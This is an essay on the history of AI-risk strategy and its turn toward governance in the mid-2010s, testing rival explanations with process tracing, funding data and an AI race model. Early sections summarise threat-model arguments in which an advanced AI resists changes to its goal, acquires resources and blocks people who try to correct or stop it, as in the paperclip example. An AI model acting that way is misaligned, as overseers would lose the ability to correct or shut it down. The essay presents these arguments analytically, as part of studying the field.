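# Why AI-risk strategy turned toward governance in the mid-2010s: the competing explanations

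## What changed between 2013 and 2018

AI-risk strategy is planning to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Around 2013 only a handful of people did this for a living, and the best known of them saw it as the technical problem of designing an AI system more capable than any human that would still do what its designers intended. Between 2014 and 2018 many of the same people and their funders also began working on governments, companies, the races between them and the institutions that might restrain those races. The governance turn is the growth of this additional work in research, funding and staff.

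The turn toward governance has five competing explanations. People in the field may have changed their minds about who would build advanced AI, and with what resources. Public results in deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks on examples) may have persuaded them that they had less time than they had thought. They may have wanted a hearing from mainstream scientists and officials, followed new philanthropic money, or seen a chance to build a profession. It is hard to choose among these explanations, largely because all of them can be true at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds to the difficulty because its staff saw much of the same evidence but kept to technical research, turning to policy and public outreach only with the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

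### Why some people expected a catastrophe

The worry is older than any of the organisations. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine. That machine could design a better one still, and human ability would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

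Later writers tried to explain why a highly capable AI system might not be docile, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces their arguments. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system could be superb at prediction and planning while pursuing any goal, including one that no human would endorse. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, resists changes to that goal and acquires resources. If both are right, a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to stop people from correcting that goal, and it may succeed if it is far more capable than they are.

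Bostrom's illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and blocks anyone who interferes, since interference means fewer paperclips. Asking instead for one million paperclips and then a shutdown fails, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it always gains a little by building more equipment to count again.

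The argument depends on the assumption, which Burden et al. single out, that an advanced AI would be an expected-utility maximiser. Such a system always picks the action with the best average result by its own measure. Humans are generally intelligent and do not obviously behave like that, so human-level ability does not require it. It is unclear whether the same holds for machines well beyond human level. Some researchers who cared a good deal about safety found the paperclip type of failure implausible, as a conversation from 2013 (below) shows.

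### Alignment, strategy, governance, regulation

Technical alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. The paperclip machine is a failure of alignment.

From about 2014 to 2017, "AI strategy research" was the usual name for the study of how governments, companies and researchers should act as AI advances. People used the term loosely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism, used it to include surveying the safety field and working out where more effort should go. A strategy researcher in those years might both model arms races and advise donors.

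Governance covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. It includes regulation, the binding rules that a government makes and enforces, but also a laboratory's policy on what to publish or an agreement between two companies to share safety findings. The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote in *AI Governance* (2018) that technical safety research deals with how AI is built, while governance research deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it.

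The distinction has practical weight, since a complete solution to the alignment problem would leave several dangers standing. Dafoe listed four routes to catastrophe:

- Lie detection, social manipulation, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to dislodge.
- Sudden shifts in military power could tempt a great power into a preventive war, or a crisis could escalate faster than humans can manage.
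- Someone could build broadly superhuman systems that do not share human values.
- Competition could wear values away over time, as each actor gives up a little of what it cares about in order to keep pace with the others.

Alignment research deals directly with the superhuman systems and hardly touches the rest. Even with those systems, Dafoe expected racing to make matters much worse, because safety measures take time and money that a competitor might not spend. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the risks similarly, but into two categories, in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He separated misalignment risks from the "strategic risks" that arise from how influential actors respond to advanced AI.

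The term "transformative AI" also recurs in documents from this period. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, chose it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) because he wanted a term that did not presuppose a superintelligent machine. He defined it as any kind of AI system that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

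### The organisations

- MIRI is a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In the 2010s it worked mainly on the mathematics of safe AI design.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Bostrom's research group at Oxford, which he founded in 2005 to study threats to humanity's future.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit dating from spring 2014, ran the field's two best-known conferences and gave out safety grants with Elon Musk's money.
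- Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and became the largest funder in this history.
- DeepMind is the AI company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010, and that Google later bought.
- OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit AI laboratory with the support of Musk and the investor Sam Altman.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the group that Dafoe started at Yale. It later moved to Oxford and has been an independent think tank since 2021.

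### The position around 2013

On 27 October 2013, five people met to argue about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, defended it. Karnofsky had called the meeting and brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. The edited transcript that MIRI (2014) published is probably the clearest dated statement of the technical camp's views.

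Yudkowsky believed that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and would not start to, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". MIRI planned to recruit people who could map the theoretical problems between current knowledge and a Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's name for an advanced AI that acts to humanity's benefit), and to raise the money to pay them. Yudkowsky had never had much hope that MIRI could take its results to a reckless project decades later and make that project's system safe. He thought the builders would have to design for safety from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees about behaviour choose a different architecture from engineers who only want something that works. He also thought that the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", which he considered the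 wrong sort of architecture for giving such guarantees.

Two expectations made this plan look sensible. The first, the small-team scenario, was that a small group with the right insights could build the first human-level AI with modest resources. The second, fast takeoff, was that AI would go from roughly human-level to far greater ability within days to months. According to Burden et al., Yudkowsky's writing from the early 2000s treated an extreme version as the default, in which the first AI able to rewrite itself would have, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world.

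If a small group can build the first advanced AI system, governments will have no conspicuous industry to watch and no large purchase to block. If the takeoff lasts weeks, no parliament or treaty body will act in time. Under these conditions, the outcome depends on whether the builders design the system correctly, and governance research can offer little except perhaps some delay.

People who were close to MIRI still disagree about whether it meant to be the small group itself. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a much later forum post by a critic who had argued against the plan since 2004, describes MIRI's aim around 2013 as building a "world-altering" Friendly AI itself. The post originally referred to taking over the world, but its author softened the wording after readers objected. One commenter who had spent years around MIRI's researchers remembered a different plan, which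 was to make progress on alignment, build a public field that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. The 2013 transcript fits neither account perfectly. Yudkowsky said that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement, but it did have to happen in a project with a level of concern far beyond anything he saw in AI at the time. On either reading, the outcome depends on a safe design in the right hands.

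According to the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) posted with the transcript, Steinhardt and Amodei called a scenario similar to the paperclip failure implausible. Karnofsky thought that many of the hardest problems would be best solved later, with the help of more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky answered that development might be faster and harder to control than anyone would like, and that there might be no time left to use the tools once they were good. Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. As an example of a future system, Amodei supposed that Google would build one with human-level vision within ten or twenty years.

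Only one camp believed in the small team, the fast takeoff and the decisive design, and the people who doubted these ideas soon had a good deal of influence. By mid-2016 Karnofsky was directing the largest funder's work on AI, Muehlhauser had joined him there, and Amodei and Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read list of research problems in machine learning. Some of the apparent change in the field's views may reflect a change in who had the money and the staff.

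Strategy research also predated 2014. Muehlhauser told the meeting that MIRI had spent most of its history on work such as strategic research and community-building. He said he had moved his own focus to technical work only at the start of 2013, partly because FHI and other groups were by then handling the rest. FHI published *Racing to the Precipice*, a formal model of an AI race, that same year.

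### The main events, 2014 to 2019

Most of these dates come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary compilation. The year for the Yale group comes from GovAI's account of its own history.

- January 2014: Google announces that it has bought DeepMind, and sets up an AI ethics board at the same time.
- Summer 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book-length case that AI far beyond human ability could be catastrophic.
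- January 2015: FLI brings AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk together at a conference in Puerto Rico.
- December 2015: OpenAI's founders announce the new laboratory.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beats the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.
- May 2016: Open Philanthropy makes risks from advanced AI a major priority for the year.
- 2016: Dafoe starts the group at Yale that becomes GovAI.
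- January 2017: FLI holds a second conference, at Asilomar in California, which produces 23 principles for AI research.
- July 2017: Dafoe drafts a research agenda for AI governance.
- August 2018: Dafoe releases version 1.0 of the agenda from Oxford.
- 2019: The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington, opens with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

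A list like this makes the turn look steadier and larger than it was. In early 2017, the year GovAI was founded, for example, Seb Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism tallied the field's funding in a guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. He mentioned the Yale team as one of several very small groups that were "starting to form", mostly on low salaries or none.

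### Technical research grew too

Farquhar's figures also rule out any explanation in which governance displaced technical work. He estimated that organisations working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligence spent $1.75 million in 2014, about $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. In 2014 nearly all the money was split roughly equally between MIRI, which did technical research, and FHI, which did mostly big-picture strategy. By 2016 more than fifty organisations had a programme of some kind. Total spending doubled that year, but strategy budgets grew by only about 20 per cent. Most of the new money went to technical research at MIRI, in universities on FLI grants, and inside companies such as DeepMind.

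Strategy's share of the money was therefore falling in the years when the governance turn is supposed to have begun. Some of the fall is an artefact of how expensive company researchers are (Farquhar assumed $300,000 each, including overheads). When a few people moved from non-profits to DeepMind or OpenAI, technical spending rose by more than technical effort did. Farquhar also left out people working on near-term AI policy. Even with generous allowances for both, the figures show that strategy was a small field growing slowly while the technical field grew fast.

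Technical research continued to attract funding after that. The University of California, Berkeley, opened a Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, and MIRI received a three-year grant of $3.75 million from the same funder in October 2017. From 2017 on, governance also began to attract its own money and staff, with the agenda, the Oxford centre and then CSET. The turn of 2014 to 2018 added governance to the field's technical work, and for most of that period the addition was modest. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a later history of the whole field, dates the explosive growth in governance to the period after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

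### What needs explaining

In 2013, Yudkowsky's hopes rested on a project that built safety in from the start. In 2018, Dafoe wrote that building the right institutions was plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the catastrophic risks, and that without them it might take a technical miracle. Explaining why AI-risk strategy turned toward governance means answering four separate questions, and an answer to one may not help answer the others.

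Governance work looks almost pointless under the small-team and fast-takeoff assumptions, so either people dropped those assumptions or the ones who took up governance had never held them. Dafoe had not ruled out sudden progress. He put the question near the front of his agenda because much of his proposed work on the kinds and sequence of AI systems would be wasted if many transformative abilities arrived at once. When governance work began is also uncertain, since FHI's 2013 race model and the strategy chapters in *Superintelligence* could count as early examples. But a separate line of work, with its own name and people who did little else, is hard to find before 2016.

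Any explanation also has to account for why the turn began in the middle of the decade instead of in 2010 or 2020. By 2014, Good's argument was half a century old, DeepMind had existed for four years, and two years had passed since neural networks made their leap in image recognition. But Google's purchase of DeepMind, Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference, OpenAI's founding and AlphaGo all fall within 27 months, so almost any theory can point to an event at about the right moment.

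A few academics can start work on a subject without pay because they find it important, as the Yale group more or less did. Growing into a centre with dozens of staff takes salaries and applicants who know that the career exists. Farquhar blamed the slow growth of non-technical work on the supply of applicants, because it was harder to say what training they needed and so harder to produce more of them.

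People who believed that AI might kill everyone mostly wrote research agendas and offered advice, rather than campaigning for laws against it. Karnofsky explained why the most influential funder preferred this approach in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016). He wrote that government regulation of AI at that time would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", since it might slow down useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He worried that people with grants to talk about misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, which would make premature regulation more likely. He wanted to fund credible, independent analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts argued against it for the foreseeable future. Prominent public calls for a halt began only in 2023, with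 an open letter from FLI.

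## How rival explanations of a strategy change can be tested

The governance turn happened only once, so nobody can rerun it without the grants or without AlphaGo to see what would change. Political scientists face the same difficulty with wars and revolutions, and many use a method called process tracing. David Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of a researcher's questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it would probably look different under a different explanation. Dafoe's research agenda could plausibly exist under all five explanations of the turn, so its existence does little to distinguish between them.

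Collier also wants careful description, with good snapshots of particular moments, before any explanation, since it is easy to explain a change that never happened. Farquhar's budget figures are one such snapshot, and they rule out the idea that governance displaced technical work.

### Four tests

The standard tests go back to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. Collier sorts them by whether failing the test rules out a hypothesis and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

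- A straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", Collier's running example, a dead racehorse trainer has a bill in his pocket for expensive women's clothing that his wife knows nothing about. Perhaps he needed money and meant to throw a race. One such clue proves little, though several can add up.
- A hoop test is necessary but not sufficient. A murder suspect must have been in town that night. Proof that he was abroad clears him, while proof that he was in town only leaves him on the list with everyone else who was.
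- A smoking-gun test is sufficient but not necessary. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, explains the name with a suspect who is holding a recently fired gun. A suspect with empty hands may still be guilty, because murderers throw guns away.
- A doubly decisive test is both. A bank camera that films the robbers' faces convicts them and clears the other suspects.

The money explanation must pass a hoop test on the order of events. If a group was doing governance work before any funder showed an interest, money cannot be why it began. Smoking-gun evidence, which would strongly support the explanation, would be a memo from the time in which a director writes that the group is opening a policy programme because a funder will pay for it.

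Few directors write such memos and fewer publish them, so failing to find one should barely weaken the explanation. TASO, a British body that evaluates university-access programmes, gives the example of someone feeling in a pocket for change. Finding nothing is strong evidence that there is no change, because a hand in the pocket would have found it. Similarly, if a funder's published list of grants is complete, a grant's absence from it is fairly strong evidence that the grant was never made. Private motives can't be checked this way, because they may never have been written down.

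### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are inferences from each explanation taken on its own.

| Explanation | When governance work starts | Who moves first | What form it takes | Who stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New beliefs about who would build advanced AI | When people come to expect large companies or states to build it, with or without a striking result | People who follow the AI industry and doubt the small-team scenario | Studies of particular companies and governments, of computing power, and of ways to limit racing | People who still expect a small team and a fast takeoff |
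| Public deep-learning results | Within months of a famous result | People whose forecasts moved most | Urgent preparation that could pay off in a few years | People whose forecasts did not move |
| The search for mainstream credibility | Once respected scientists and officials will listen | University groups and conference organisers | Principles, journal articles and near-term problems, with no call for a halt | Groups whose supporters care little about mainstream opinion |
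| New philanthropic money | After a large funder signals its interest | Groups close to the funder, and new groups that form in order to apply | Whatever the funder asks for | Groups with other donors, or with grants for technical work |
| Field-building opportunity | Once more people want to help than technical research can absorb | Career advisers, young social scientists and lawyers | Research agendas, fellowships and junior posts | Groups that want a few exceptional mathematicians |

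The deep-learning explanation is the easiest to refute with dates, because anyone can look up when a famous result appeared. Shorter timelines (earlier estimates of when human-level AI will arrive) are a reason to act sooner, but they are as much a reason to do technical research, which received most of the new money before 2017. To explain why AlphaGo would lead people to governance, one has to add another assumption, such as a belief that technical work would not be finished in time.

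Published work can't easily distinguish the credibility explanation from the field-building one, since both predict sober research agendas. Private documents would help more. If people were softening their message to be taken seriously, they should have written more bluntly to each other than in public. If they were mainly trying to recruit, their private and published writing should sound much the same, and the agendas should contain many questions that newcomers could start on.

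MIRI's absence from governance is consistent with almost any of the explanations, so it does little to distinguish between them. Its leaders' views in 2013 fit several entries in the last column of the table, and its later grant for technical research fits the entry about money. The timing of its reversal in 2024 may be better evidence.

### Explanations that can both be true

In Collier's scheme, a hypothesis that passes a test weakens its rivals. That makes sense for a murder with one killer, but less sense for an event with several causes. A cigarette may explain why a forest fire started and a dry wind why it spread across the whole hillside, so an investigator who finds the cigarette has learned nothing about the wind.

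Different causes could easily explain different parts of the turn. New beliefs might explain why the Yale group began, and philanthropic money might explain why CSET could open at the size it did. One cause can also work through another. If Karnofsky came to think that institutions mattered and then directed grants accordingly, his beliefs contributed to the turn through those grants. The money could still have been decisive for a recipient who might otherwise have studied nuclear weapons.

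It helps to consider the start and the scale of the turn toward governance separately, and to ask in each case what would have happened without a given cause. A doubly decisive test, which would confirm one of the five explanations and rule out the others, is probably unavailable, because more than one of them may be true.

### Two early calls for regulation

Narrower claims do exclude each other. For example, interest in governance either started with AlphaGo or came earlier, and two well-known people had called for AI regulation before AlphaGo's match in March 2016.

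On 24 October 2014, Elon Musk took audience questions at the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as saying he was increasingly inclined to want "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk whose advisory board Musk had joined some months earlier, published an almost identical transcript within about a week. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI* places the passage at 1:07:23 in the video. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* covers Musk's plans for rockets and Mars but omits the remark.

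Sam Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2* made a much more detailed call for the US and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He thought the United States would need a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and past a certain point the rules might confine development to computers with no network connection, or require a human to approve each step of a program's self-improvement. The post is undated, but Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), published on 6 March, places it in that week.

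Taken literally, the AlphaGo claim fails a hoop test, since a match in 2016 cannot have caused a remark made 17 months earlier. A defender would presumably retreat to a softer version, in which a couple of famous people spoke up early but the people who later did governance work took no interest until AlphaGo. TASO warns that the more someone modifies a hypothesis to fit awkward evidence, the more important it is to find and test new predictions. The softer version does make one, that people inside the field paid little attention to regulation before March 2016.

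Bayes' rule shows how far the two calls should shift an opinion about the softer version:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one claim seems than the other before looking at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the interest came before AlphaGo, divided by its probability if AlphaGo started the interest. Suppose someone begins by favouring the AlphaGo explanation three to one, so the prior odds that the interest came earlier are 1/3. Suppose also that the two calls had a 60 per cent chance of happening if the interest came earlier and a 10 per cent chance if AlphaGo started it. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and the posterior odds are 1/3 × 6 = 2, which is a 67 per cent probability that the interest came earlier.

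All of these probabilities are illustrative, as are the others in the table. Nobody has measured them.

| Prior probability of "earlier" | Chance of the calls if "earlier" | Chance of the calls if AlphaGo | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability of "earlier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 67% |
| 25% | 60% | 30% | 2 | 40% |
| 25% | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
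| 10% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

Most of the disagreement will be about the third column. Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, as Live Science noted. A billionaire who reads an alarming book may well call for regulation whatever researchers are doing, and anyone who thinks so should put the chance at 30 or even 50 per cent. But Altman thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser for reading drafts, so three of the five people at MIRI's 2013 strategy meeting read a proposal for AI regulation a year before the match. Reading a draft is not agreeing with it (Karnofsky was openly wary of regulation in 2016), but it counts against the idea that the field had not thought about regulation.

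The table treats the two calls as one piece of evidence because they may not be independent. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be 9, which would raise a prior of 25 per cent to 75 per cent. But if Altman was partly following Musk, his post might have a ratio of only 1.2, and the two calls would raise the prior to about 55 per cent. VentureBeat reported at the time that the post followed recent comments on AI by Musk and Bill Gates. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024) in Musk's suit against OpenAI alleges that Altman approached Musk in early March 2015 to draft an open letter to the US government about regulation. If that is true, the two men were working together on the subject at about the time Altman's post appeared.

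Miles Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) provides evidence that depends less on Musk. Brundage wrote this review of Bostrom's book at a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, and the journal *Futures* received it seven weeks before the MIT event. He revised it in July 2015, so we can only be sure that any particular sentence existed by then, which is still before AlphaGo.

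None of this rules out earlier deep-learning results as a cause. In a footnote, Altman wrote that neural networks had done better than he expected, and he mentioned programs that captioned photographs and beat humans at unfamiliar video games. He also thought that a group of very smart people with a lot of resources was more likely to build superhuman AI than a lone wolf in a garage, which the first explanation would predict. The calculation puts the start of the change before March 2016 but doesn't identify its cause.

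The political scientist Andrew Bennett concludes in a chapter on programme evaluation that explicit Bayesian process tracing is promising, but that nobody has yet proved it improves causal inference. For explaining the turn toward governance, its main use is to make people say which probabilities they disagree about.

### Which sources deserve more trust

Statements made at the time are the best evidence of what people believed, because the people making them did not know what would happen next. Grant records are the second best. They are better than any statement for dates and amounts, but they show what a funder paid for and much less about why the recipient wanted to do the work. Outside critics' accounts rank third, and later recollections rank last.

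A statement from the time can still have been written to win someone over. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI to Musk and promised to support all regulation "aggressively". Musk's lawyers say that Altman was feigning altruism to get money out of him. Although both appear on the same page, the email belongs in the first rank of evidence and the lawyers' reading of it, written nine years later, belongs in the last.

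Critics have no reason to protect the field's self-image, but they have interests of their own. Ben Goertzel (2015) read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps for restricting it to a few government-approved researchers. Goertzel chaired an AI company, and such rules might have put him out of business. His article is decent evidence that outsiders connected AI risk with government control by late 2015, but weaker evidence of what Bostrom wanted.

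Recollections suffer from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one saw it coming and to remember one's old opinions as closer to the outcome than they were. They also leave out dull events in favor of famous ones. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), from Musk's first suit against Altman and OpenAI, explains his alarm at Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. Just before that, it describes AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, as one of DeepMind's "initial developments", although DeepMind did not unveil AlphaZero until 2017. The amended complaint describes the purchase without mentioning AlphaZero.

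Self-interest also makes later accounts less reliable. In his 2024 complaint, Musk presents his main fear as AI in the hands of a closed, for-profit company, which is also what he accuses OpenAI of having become. Neither transcript of his 2014 remarks at MIT mentions Google or profit. He may already have had this worry and not raised it then, but the later account is the one his case needed. OpenAI planned to present him at trial as an unreliable narrator, according to Fortune (2026).

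People in AI-risk strategy have a milder version of the same problem. They and their donors tend to admire changing one's mind in response to evidence, so new beliefs and deep-learning results are respectable reasons for a change of plan. People are less willing to admit that they wanted to be taken seriously, to get a large grant or to get a good job. Their own accounts will therefore probably overstate the first two explanations and understate the other three. If an organisation admits that it changed strategy to get funding, that should count as stronger evidence than a claim that it was persuaded by arguments.

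## New beliefs about who would build advanced AI, and with what resources

According to the first explanation, people took up governance because they changed their minds about who would build advanced AI. If a small team built it, a government would have nothing to watch before a breakthrough and little time to act after one.

If building advanced AI takes years of work in large laboratories and huge amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, few organisations can afford to do it. Their chips would come from known factories, fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have something to look for. The years of work would also leave time to negotiate. Someone who comes to expect this has a reason to study companies, ministries and treaties, even if their opinion of the alignment problem has not changed.

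An agreement to restrain AI development is much harder to keep when more groups are capable of building it. Among n groups there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 capable groups form 4,950 pairs that must trust each other, while 5 groups form 10. If each pair independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a bargain, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all 10 pairs keep it, but effectively no chance that all 4,950 do. This overstates the difference, because the groups could answer to a common inspector instead of watching each other. The inspector would still have to deal with 100 groups rather than 5, and would have to know that all 100 exist.

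Each step in this reasoning can fail separately. A large laboratory might lead because it employs the best researchers, in which case there would be few actors but no special hardware to trace. Progress could also be rapid even if compute is expensive. Dafoe listed a "hardware overhang" as one possible route to rapid progress, in which a large stock of computers already exists when someone finds an algorithm that makes much better use of it.

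Governance also has some use under a fast takeoff. In a later essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe argued that people who expect rapid self-improvement soon should concentrate on the groups most likely to build superintelligence, and help them get the best culture, organisation and safety expertise. He argued that people who expect AI to spread through the economy as electricity did should pay more attention to existing institutions and want help from social scientists and policymakers. A shift away from expecting a fast takeoff would therefore explain why governance work became broader, but a 2013 paper suggests that the shift wasn't necessary for the work to begin.

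### The race model of 2013

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first AI. They assumed that this AI would be very powerful and that a team could get ahead by skimping on safety. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ sets how much capability matters. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.
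- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0 whoever causes it. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

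The result depends on what the teams know. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e to that team, so it gains εse/μ. Against this, the team runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

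s = μ/(en)

and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends only on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ. It gains from doing so only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which is what letting the leader win is worth to it. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, without giving the runner-up an incentive to overtake it.

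The table applies these formulas with μ = 2. The percentages only illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability | Disaster if each knows its own | Disaster if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 100 | 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

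More teams usually means more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

Lower enmity (e) always makes the race safer. Information about capabilities makes it more dangerous, which surprised the three researchers, and the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other quantities. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when every team knows both.

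Based on this, they suggested building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims, or encouraging teams to merge into joint projects. They also suggested steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. Five years later, Dafoe asked in his agenda whether one of the model's conclusions, that a close race is dangerous, was robust. He cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

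*Racing to the Precipice* dates from October 2013, the month of MIRI's strategy meeting, and Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow at MIRI. Its model has no variable for money, chips or time, so a team could be Google or a group of four people. The researchers also kept a central assumption of the older picture, that whoever came first would gain an enormous advantage. People could evidently think in some detail about coordination between AI developers without believing that compute would decide the race, and without giving up the idea of a decisive first AI. But nobody can persuade two teams to merge without knowing who they are, so the advice makes most sense if the serious contenders are large enough to find.

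In this model, the compute argument implies that risk could rise or fall. Armstrong and colleagues argued that total ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but had no idea how hard AI was. If compute largely determines capability, the hardware that makes inspection possible also lets a laboratory estimate its own position from its chips and its rivals' positions from theirs. Expensive hardware might shrink the field from 100 ignorant teams to 5 well-informed ones, which lowers the risk in the top half of the table from 98 per cent to 67 per cent. But with the number of teams fixed at two, the same knowledge raises the risk from zero to 42 per cent.

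### Large laboratories first, compute later

The explanation combines two beliefs that became common at different times. One is that large, well-funded laboratories would lead AI development. The other is that access to compute would largely determine how far and how fast they progressed.

The belief that large laboratories would build advanced AI came first. At the 2013 meeting, Amodei was already imagining that Google would build a future system. Google bought DeepMind three months later, and in early 2015 Altman thought that a well-resourced group was more likely to build advanced AI than someone working alone. In May 2016 Karnofsky listed six heavily funded laboratories that had started since 2010, including DeepMind, acquired for $500 million, and OpenAI, whose funders had committed $1 billion. The belief appeared early enough to have influenced the group that Dafoe started at Yale that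 year, so the large-laboratory version of the explanation passes its hoop test.

It is less clear that these people had changed their minds, since Amodei and Karnofsky were already among the doubters at the 2013 meeting.

The evidence on compute is later and comes from OpenAI, which published its own account, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, in March 2024, a few days after Musk sued. According to this account, OpenAI's leaders realised in early 2017 that building human-level AI would take vast amounts of compute and therefore billions of dollars a year. OpenAI had an obvious motive for saying so, because the claim explains why a non-profit sought investors. The date may well be right, but it rests on a recollection from seven years later and concerns what one laboratory thought in private.

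Two publications made the public case for the importance of computing power in 2018. Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* examined how chips and their supply chains might shape the future of AI. Hwang complained that many analyses of AI's social effects had hardly considered hardware, except to note that there was much more of it. In May, Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*. As Dafoe summarised it, the total compute used to train leading AI applications seemed to have doubled every 3.5 months for five years.

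Five years at that rate is about 17 doublings, or growth of roughly 140,000 times. Dafoe also cited an AI Impacts estimate that the amount of computing a dollar could buy was doubling only every three to five years, which means it grew two or three times over the same period. Cheaper chips therefore explain very little of the growth. Most of it must have come from developers using more chips, or more specialised ones, and running them for longer. If that continued, the computing would soon be too expensive for almost everyone except governments and the richest companies, leaving few actors able to build advanced AI.

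*AI and Compute* describes how much compute developers had used but leaves open how much more capable AI would become with more compute. Dafoe treated this as a research question in August 2018, asking how far performance scales with training time, data and compute.

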